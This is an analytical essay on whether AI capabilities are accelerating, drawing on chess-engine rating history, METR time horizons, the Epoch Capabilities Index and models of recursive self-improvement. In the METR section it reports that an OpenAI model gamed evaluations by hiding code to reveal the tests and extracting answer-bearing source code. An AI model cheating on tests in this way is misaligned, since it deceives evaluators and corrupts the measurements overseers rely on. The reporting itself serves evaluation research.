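Recent versions of the interval argument often use benchmarks instead of games. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months later. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. According to ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% on 3 September.

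Both scores rose quickly by the standards of computer chess. If the problems behaved like chess opponents who were all equally strong, going from 5% to 97.6% would require a gain of about 1,150 Elo points, and going from 0.5% to 62.7% would require about 1,000. Chess programs needed twenty years or more to gain that much. But each benchmark gives only one average speed, so it can't show whether progress was speeding up.

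The test conditions also changed. The 5% score was on the original 50 Tier 4 problems, while the 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in an answer key can lower scores until someone corrects them. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also tested Astra on the same day with different software connecting the model to the games, including features OpenAI designed to manage its memory. With that software, Astra scored 99.9%, a gain of 37 percentage points, which was more than the best score had risen in the four months after the launch.

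If beating Kasparov in a match had become a benchmark on the day he beat Deep Blue in February 1996, it would have lasted 15 months, about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4. It would have fallen that quickly because Deep Blue was already nearly good enough when it began, since computer chess ratings weren't climbing unusually fast at the time.

Test designers now aim for roughly that starting point. They want a benchmark that current systems fail, so they avoid or discard questions that those systems can easily answer. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), for example, the program that picks the positions keeps only those where the simulated player missed the best move, then discards most of those where the best move just captures a piece without losing anything in return. It finds about one usable position in every five games.

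A system will also master a test quickly if the questions are all similarly hard. Suppose a system's ability rises by 10 units every year. It takes four years to go from the easiest question to the hardest on an old test that spans 40 units of difficulty, but only one year on a newer test that spans 10, even though its rate of improvement is the same.

People who cite the short lifetimes of benchmarks also tend to choose ones that AI systems mastered quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many subjects, came out in January 2025, six months before FrontierMath Tier 4, and AI systems are taking longer to master it.

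### Language models learning chess

One way to hold the task fixed is to have a different kind of machine learn chess. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text, and their makers don't design them as chess programs. If AI progress speeds itself up in all areas, one might expect these models to master the game much faster than the programs that started in 1957.

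According to *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most language models in 2024 could barely compete with an opponent that chose its moves at random. They lost by breaking the rules or failed to win within 200 moves. In 2025, models that reason at length before answering did far better, and the testers added a chess engine as an opponent. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) ranked over 50 models by their results against the random player and estimated Elo ratings for the best of them from games against an engine.

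The ratings vary widely with the conditions. OpenAI's o3 received about 758 in those engine games at a low-effort setting. In August 2025 it won a chess competition between language models run by Kaggle, and Chessdom (2025) gives its estimated human rating there as 1686. The models worked only from text, without tools or warnings about illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that o3's rating was about 1200. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by more than 900 points, a gain that would have taken chess programs nearly two decades.

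Puzzles give different results again. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested each model on the same 1,000 positions. GPT-4 solved 19.5% and GPT-4o, released about a year later, solved 50.1%, although it still gave an illegal move 12.7% of the time. The gain was 743 points in the project's adjusted ratings.

Google's models led Kaggle's chess ranking in early 2026. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a significant improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. *ChessBench* (2026) has the most recent ratings, from July 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 1149 and GPT-5.5 second at 1119. These ratings warrant some caution because the report lists Anthropic's Claude as its author and repeats another site's figures. They also predate GPT-6 Astra.

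The report attributes the low ratings to models losing track of the board. When Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, its share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73%. This is good evidence that models have difficulty working out which moves are legal, but that difficulty can't fully explain the low ratings. GPT-5.4 had the best record for legal play but ranked only fourth in strength, 120 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made illegal moves more often.

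*ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games and also found weak play. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

The best model solved fewer than 40% of Epoch AI's puzzles when the benchmark came out in December 2025. Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 each tried about 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. With so few puzzles, each person's score could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI released a second version in October 2026, partly because some models had reached their text limit before submitting a move, and found that scores were broadly similar under the new rules.

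Within about two years, language models went from losing to opponents that moved at random to playing like a novice or, by the most generous estimate, a decent club player. The first chess programs took eleven years to get from Bernstein's program to Mac Hack's rating of 1529. This suggests that language models improved faster at first, but their progress hasn't been smooth. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached about 1800 when testers gave it the moves of a game as text to continue, higher than most later models have scored in other tests.

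Christiano's point about investment may explain the slow progress since then, because AI companies have little reason to make language models good at chess. Researchers who do train for chess get results quickly. A team at Google DeepMind trained a neural network of the same basic type on 10 million games in which the chess program Stockfish had scored the moves. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games without searching ahead. This is a case of AI progress helping further progress, because an earlier chess program helped train a later one, though Stockfish was still much stronger than the network.

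A language model can also get its skill more directly, from part of an existing chess engine. In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model with a rating of 2697, about grandmaster level. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that Queen contains a network taken from the chess engine Leela, which processes the board position and passes its output to the language model. The network alone rates 2987, while the language model without it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

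## How to test a trend, and what measurements of 2023 to 2026 show

Language models' chess ratings vary too much from test to test to show whether AI systems in general are improving faster every year. Two longer records cover more of what these systems do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by the research non-profit METR, starts in 2019, and the Epoch Capabilities Index starts in late 2021. Both rose faster after 2024 than before. But anyone can find a speed-up in almost any record by choosing where to start, so it helps to settle on a procedure before looking at the numbers.

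A test of a trend must start with a choice of scale and dates. The same progress has a different shape when plotted as ratings, odds or expected scores, and a record that starts just after a lull makes later progress look fast. The next step is to fit several curves, including one that slows down, to every measurement between those dates, because software that fits only exponential curves will report a doubling time for any data. The last step is to refit the curves with each measurement left out in turn. If the result changes a lot, it depends on the system that was left out.

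Inputs such as spending and compute need a separate check, because faster growth in them can also speed up progress. A flexible enough curve can fit any past data, so the hardest test is whether it predicts measurements that weren't used to fit it.

### The procedure on chess

Suppose someone had tried this in the spring of 1978, when four ratings were available: 800 for Bernstein's program in 1957, 1529 for Mac Hack at the end of 1968, 1722 for Chess 4.5 in July 1976 and 2040 for Chess 4.6 in April 1978. The target is the level of the world champion, Anatoly Karpov, whose FIDE rating was a little above 2700, or roughly 2800 on the US scale.

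A straight line fitted to the four ratings rises 55 points a year and reaches 2800 in late 1993, about three and a half years before Deep Blue's win. The table compares it with two other curves. In one, the yearly gain grows by the same amount every year, fast enough to double between 1957 and 1977. In the other, the yearly gain changes at whatever steady rate fits best, and it falls from 65 points in 1957 to 44 in 1978. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error on the four ratings.

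| Curve | Typical miss, 1957–1978 | Rating in mid-1989 | Rating in May 1997 | Reaches 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising pace | 106 | 2911 | 3695 | 1988 |
| Steady pace | 90 | 2569 | 2998 | 1993 |
| Falling pace | 87 | 2375 | 2608 | 2006 |
| What happened | | 2551 | About 2800 | 1997 |

These curves fit the ratings available in 1978 about equally well, with typical errors that differ by less than 20 points, but the dates they predict for a machine champion are 18 years apart. By 1989 the steady line was closest, at only 18 points too high, while the rising curve was 360 points too high and the falling curve 176 too low. By 1997 the steady line was about 200 points too high and the falling curve about 190 too low. The actual rating lay between them, which fits the mild slowdown in the longer chess record.

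The forecast also depends heavily on individual ratings. Without Chess 4.5, the straight line reaches 2800 in 1990, and without Chess 4.6, in 1996. The 800 rating for Bernstein's 1957 program is a guess. If the program really played at 1200, the forecast moves ten years later, to 2003.

All these dates also assume that computers would keep getting faster. If computers had stopped getting faster in 1978, and better programs had supplied half the usual gain, the straight line would have reached 2800 in about 2009.

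### How tasks become a time horizon

General AI systems have no champion to beat, and fixed benchmarks have a top score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A system's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

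METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as possible and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, so that one very slow attempt counts for less. Each AI system then tries each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve for that system's chance of success. If t is the human time for a task, h is the system's horizon and β (beta) says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, then

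chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with each task in place of an opponent and the logarithm of its human time in place of the opponent's rating. A system with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1 completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Real curves are shallower. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

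A horizon of 12 hours measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works on them. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so they take longer than somebody who already knows the project. The 50% chance of success also doesn't apply evenly to every task of that length. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

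### Three doubling times from one record

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 using a larger set of 228 tasks. Its table gives a different doubling time for each starting date.

| Start of the series | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of growth rate shifts the forecast by up to 17 months. The longest horizon in the table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From there, the horizon would reach one working month, about 167 hours, in July 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle rate and February 2027 at the fastest.

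Either super-exponential growth or a single change of pace can make the doubling time shorter the later one starts counting. Suppose horizons had doubled once a year from 2019 to 2023, then four times a year in 2024 and 2025. Counting from 2019 gives 13 doublings in seven years, or one every 197 days. Counting from 2023 gives nine in three years, or one every 122 days, and counting from 2024 gives one every 91 days. These hypothetical doubling times are close to the ones METR measured, even though the example has no continuing acceleration. The comparison is loose because METR fits lines to the data instead of counting doublings.

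Starting a series in 2024 is also a problem because it leaves out the slow months just before. METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version.

Noise explains part of the difference too. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days instead of 131 since 2023, and 109 instead of 89 since 2024. METR's change to the set of tasks lowered its estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the systems themselves were the same. METR's margin of error for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, and it gives none for the 89-day estimate.

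Noise is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, because later systems confirmed it. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. A seven-month doubling time predicts 2.4-fold growth over the next nine months. According to METR (2026), horizons actually grew about sixfold, which means they doubled every three and a half months. The systems behind this growth didn't exist when Kwa and colleagues published their paper, so they are a fair test of whether the trend had accelerated.

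### Where the measurements become unreliable

Testing whether the pace has risen again since then requires good measurements of the newest systems, which are the hardest to measure. METR's set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours.

Those estimates are rough. Where METR also had measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of them. Some tasks rank among the longest because somebody overestimated them, so the longest tasks as a group are probably shorter than estimated, and the best systems' horizons are probably too long. METR's attempt to correct for this cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half, but METR couldn't rule out that the right cut was zero or 60%.

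The same analysis explained a mistake METR had fixed on 3 March. METR's software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. For a strong system that still passes most of the long tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to check it. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the January doubling times are probably slightly too short.

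The newest measurements are sensitive to how a model does on a few tasks. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. Opus 4.6 actually fails some very easy tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR instead left out the tasks it had published, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

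A 40% cut in a horizon is about three quarters of a doubling, or two months of progress at the 89-day rate. An error of this size hardly matters over the whole period since 2019, but in the last reading it is too large for judging whether the pace changed between one winter and the next summer.

The problem became much worse in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test or breaking the task's rules. For example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its answer would face, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

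| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rules is clearly right. A system that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting its cheating attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the system with work it didn't do. Excluding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle row is more than five working years. The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates and about two and a half years at the slowest. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark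 scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems.

The three doubling times predict the following horizons, in hours, for 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. For April, the table uses roughly 17 hours, which the website Globaia gives as METR's longest horizon.

| Reading | 197 days | 131 days | 89 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12, or 7 without public tasks |
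| Longest horizon, April | 9 | 11 | 16 | About 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | 11 | 17 | 28 | 11, 71 or over 270 |

The February and April readings fit the faster rates better. But METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from about half of 320 minutes to more than twice that, so every prediction in the table could be off by a factor of two. METR also warns that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Sol falls exactly on the slowest trend under METR's usual rule, but above all three trends under the other two rules. The 2026 readings can't show whether growth has sped up again, stayed the same or slowed since the change around 2024.

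### S-shaped curves and METR's replies

The same record can also be read the opposite way, as a sign that growth is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's older estimates up to November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The best horizons METR had measured around June 2025 were roughly 100 minutes, so the fit implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. The prediction soon failed. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data used for the fit, had a horizon of about five hours, although its margin of error included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the lowest of METR's adjusted estimates for it is over five hours.

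The error measure Ge and colleagues used made their curve's fit look better than it was. They report an average squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, with horizons in minutes. Because errors are squared, missing a 100-minute horizon by 20 minutes counts 400 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by one minute, though the second error is proportionally larger. The result therefore depended mainly on the last few systems, which have the longest horizons. METR's curve was fitted to minimise proportional errors, so comparing the two curves by squared error in minutes isn't like for like, as the paper acknowledges.

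The paper's second, more interesting model treats a system's ability as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning training, in which developers train a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Ge and colleagues prove that if several such curves take off one after another, their product can keep growing fast until the last one passes its turning point, and then levels off. In their fit, the curve for basic models passed its turning point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning training does so in June 2026. METR's measurements stopped being reliable just as that date arrived, so nobody has tested the prediction properly yet. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the chess exercise supports them on this point.

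METR replies to such proposals that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that when only the left-hand side of an S-shaped curve is available to fit, tiny changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. The failed ceiling of three and a half hours is a good example. METR also says that an exponential fits much better than either a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, but that comparison used systems released up to March 2025. It is good evidence against a straight line in minutes, but it includes too few later systems to show whether the doubling time changed in 2024.

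A subtler objection is to METR's assumption that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 systems without that assumption. They found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are roughly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

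Between late 2023 and February 2025, the length of task that the best systems could complete rose from under four minutes, with GPT-4, to an hour, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If tasks in this range were unusually easy for their length, progress during that period could look faster than it was.

But Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. If the flat stretch had caused the speed-up, the speed-up should have disappeared from that graph. Their work is a good reason not to take a 10-minute horizon literally, but it leaves the shape of the trend mostly unchanged, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

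### Combining benchmarks in the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index helps to check METR's record because it uses different tests. Epoch AI built the index because most benchmarks are of little use after one to three years. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it explained that the index links nearly 40 benchmarks.

The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who took different exams. Suppose system A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, while system B has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. A's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, and comparing A's and B's scores on it shows how much stronger B is. If success falls with difficulty at the same rate on both benchmarks, the formula predicts that B would score about 99% on the easy one. With enough overlaps like this, researchers can place a system from 2022 and one from 2026 on the same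 scale even if the two never took the same test.

As with Elo, the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between those two systems. A straight line on this scale is compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizons, because both the index and the logarithm of the horizon are related to the odds of success.

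According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It advises caution with scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain. Here are some of the leading systems from the data Epoch AI published with its analysis, with the points gained per year since the row above.

| Date | System | Index | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
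| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 20 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 13 |

Like METR's horizons, the index hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. It then rose sharply during 2024, and in 2025 it rose faster than in 2022 but more slowly than in 2024. Single steps are noisy, since GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133. The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting point. From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus the index gained only about 4 points a year, half of Epoch AI's figure for the earlier period, so the later speed-up would be nearly fourfold instead of 90%.

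If progress were still accelerating, the pace should have kept rising after 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Another near-doubling of the pace, like the one in April 2024, would have brought it close to 30 points a year. Two years at a steady pace is much better evidence for a single increase in pace than for continuing acceleration, although noise could be hiding a change of a point or two in the annual rate.

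### Eight curves on four records

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also follows most of the procedure set out above. It used four records: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola, starting with only the early systems. It then predicted later results, added one more system and repeated the process. It scored the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each fit. To see how much the ranking depended on single systems, it dropped data points and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

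On three of the four records, another model did better than a single straight line. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For METR's horizons, this means exponential growth at one rate and then at a faster rate.

Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well as the pair of lines on individual records, so the test doesn't exclude them. The pair of lines also had the advantage of hindsight, because Epoch AI divided the systems at a point where it already knew that something had changed. Nobody in early 2024 could have drawn the second line. The three records showing a speed-up are also less independent than they seem, because all three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, which makes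 it easy to train systems on them.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. A system gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers haven't trained for. But the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

Estimates of the size of the speed-up differ even for the same measurements. Epoch AI estimates that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024, while METR's own doubling times of 197 and 89 days imply that growth became more than twice as fast. These comparisons cover different periods and assume different curves, so neither is simply wrong, but the claim that progress "doubled" in 2024 relies on only one of them.

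### Reasoning training and compute as causes

Reasoning training is the most obvious explanation for a step up in 2024. The timing fits METR's record well, since Epoch AI found a change there a month after o1-preview's release. It fits the index less well, because the break there came in April 2024, five months before the release. But the estimated date of a break in such a noisy series could easily be a few months off, and the near-standstill before this one would make the estimate earlier.

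Other evidence supports this. On the index, models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year since September 2024, no faster than before. If more money or bigger computers had sped up everything, those models should have improved faster too, and so should scores on WeirdML. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because once reasoning models were clearly better, companies had little reason to put their best work into models without reasoning training.

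The effect of compute is harder to separate from that of the new method, however. Reasoning models do far more calculation for each answer, and Epoch AI notes that companies increased this calculation, expanded reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and introduced written-out reasoning within the same few months. Some of the gain is therefore like the gain a chess program such as Stockfish gets from more time per move, with no change to the program itself.

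Part of the speed-up could also be temporary. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reasoning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips, but after that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. Stockfish improved rapidly after it adopted a neural network, then slowed in a similar way. The Epoch index has risen at its new pace for about two years without slowing, so either companies can still shift more of their compute to reasoning or other improvements have replaced this source of growth.

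A more recent claim would be a second step if it holds up. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, apparently meaning its pace. The assessment used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. The public version of the index had shown no comparable rise by September.

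## When improvements in AI would speed up further improvement

AI progress sped up around 2024, but reasoning training and extra compute could explain that without any help from AI itself. The feedback argument says that AI will eventually do the improving. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its classic form in a 1965 paper. It has four steps:

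1. People will one day build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People managed to build the ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

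The last step of the argument is the weak one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that better machines can't supply. Even if a machine can design a successor, the work could take any length of time. If each generation takes twice as long to design as the one before, machines keep improving forever, but more and more slowly.

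Recent versions of the argument start from AI that can do all the work of AI research about as well as people can, rather than from an ultraintelligent machine.

Chess never had this loop because no chess program designed its successor, so the 47 years neither confirm nor refute Good's argument. The closest case in chess is AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself, so its opponents improved as it did. But its learning method stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it. Chess can still help with the narrower question of how quickly improvements get harder to find, and Good's conclusion depends on the answer.

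### The condition for ever shorter doublings

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A be software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful research that AI can do with a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be all the research that anyone has done so far. The usual assumption is that every doubling of R brings the same number of doublings of A. That number is r, the returns to research, and in suitable units

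A = R^r.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson defend this assumption in their 2025 report for Forethought. People find the easiest ideas first, so progress needs more and more work, but each idea improves the software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Many technologies follow a similar rule. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of the number ever made.

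To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do the work, so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) / 2 = last doubling time × 2^((1−r)/r).

If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last one, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. Each case in the table starts with a doubling time of 12 months.

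| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Doubling times in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 12, 16, 22, 29 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 41 months, so r would have to fall at some point. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1.

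Growth in A can still accelerate when r is below 1. In the third row, A rises from 1 to 2 in 12 months, then from 2 to 4 in 16 months, so the average gain per month grows by half. A grows by the same amount each month only when r is 0.5. An r of 0.7 would therefore support the mildest form of the snowball claim and contradict the form that predicts an explosion.

The derivation relies on several assumptions:

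- The hardware stays fixed, and AI does all the research.
- Research needs nothing except researchers, and twice as many of them get twice as much done.
- Better software goes to work at once, without months of training first.
- The value of r stays the same. It can't do so forever, because any given set of computers has some limit to what software can get out of it, and at that limit r is 0.

Holding hardware constant makes the condition for an explosion stricter than it would be in practice. If r is 0.7 but the compute available for research also doubles every year, the time A takes to double stops growing and settles at about five months. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* accordingly treats an explosion from software alone as much harder to achieve than one in which software and hardware improve together.

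Progress can also jump to a higher speed without continuing to accelerate. A company that can train a leading AI system has enough compute to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. Once these copies can replace human researchers, software efficiency might go from doubling every six months to every month or two, whatever the value of r. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software then becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, even though progress slows throughout.

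Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is r, the second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the third is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. The simple derivation sets the second and third to 1. If both were 0.8, an r of 1.5 would give a product of 0.96, and progress would slow down.

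They also express the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents launched. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, and at that pace a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity about sevenfold every year.

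### What more testing brought Stockfish

Testing Good's argument in full would require AI to do the research. But r describes how much improvement a given amount of research produces, so it can be estimated from the large amount of research people have already done on chess programs. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Of the estimates from chess, theirs is the most relevant to the feedback argument because it measures how quickly improvements got harder to find.

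They first converted rating gains into efficiency gains. According to the Stockfish project's figures, a program that runs twice as fast gains about 99 rating points. A new version that plays 99 points better on the same computer therefore counts as twice as efficient, and one that plays 198 points better counts as four times as efficient. This gave them 255 measurements. For research input, they used the number of tests that Stockfish's developers completed each day on Fishtest, their system for trying out proposed changes.

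They then fitted a standard model from economics, due to Charles Jones. If A is efficiency, I is the number of tests a day and k is a constant, then

percentage growth of A = k × A^(−β) × I^λ.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly growth slows as the program gets better, and λ (lambda) describes how much growth speeds up with extra testing. Dividing λ by β gives r. When λ is 1, this model is the same as the simple rule A = R^r.

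The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83. Erdil and colleagues give a standard error of 0.15 but no interval. The central estimate is just below the threshold, but a range of two standard errors either way, roughly 0.5 to 1.1, extends above it.

If Stockfish had been able to do its developers' work, progress at these values would have slowed gradually, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 6% longer than the one before. The simple formula gives 16% because it assumes that doubling the testing doubles the speed of progress. With a λ of 0.39, twice as many tests a day made progress only about 31% faster.

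A cruder way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by the growth rate of its testing (23% a year), which gives a very different answer, 2.4. This method works only if both quantities have been growing exponentially for long enough to reach a stable relationship, and in this case they hadn't.

The chess data are much more useful than most data on research because they show a link between effort and progress. If testing had no effect on progress, a link as strong as the one Erdil and colleagues found would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand. When they ran the same check on the productivity of the whole United States economy, the number of researchers had no statistically clear effect. Still, developers may test more when progress looks promising, which would make extra testing look more useful than it is.

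Converting rating points to efficiency adds further uncertainty that the standard error leaves out. In this model, r is inversely proportional to the number of points gained per doubling of speed. The figure of 99 points agrees with the Fishtest data for games of about a minute a side. In ten-second games, a doubling is worth about 146 points, which would lower r to 0.56. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 3 gained only about 63 points per doubling, which would raise r to 1.3. These alternatives are less suitable than 99 if the rating gains come from longer games between similar versions, but they give values of r ranging from well below the threshold to well above it.

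Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against an explosion, provided that AI research resembles improving a chess engine. The problems with the conversion justify calling the evidence weak.

### Estimates for AI software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r in four other fields, including SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers determine whether any set of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits.

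| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but the evidence behind them is thin. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each field, covering years or decades, and they measured research by counting the people who published papers. The condition is also derived using the compute needed to run a system, while the image-recognition estimate is based on the compute needed to train one and the reinforcement-learning estimate on the amount of experience one needs. These can improve at different rates.

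Forethought used these results, among others, to estimate r for AI software in general. It also considered algorithms of all kinds. Their typical efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then raised its estimate because techniques applied after a model's main training bring further gains, and because better software can do new things as well as do old things more efficiently. Each of these might double r. Its resulting best guess for r was 1 to 4.

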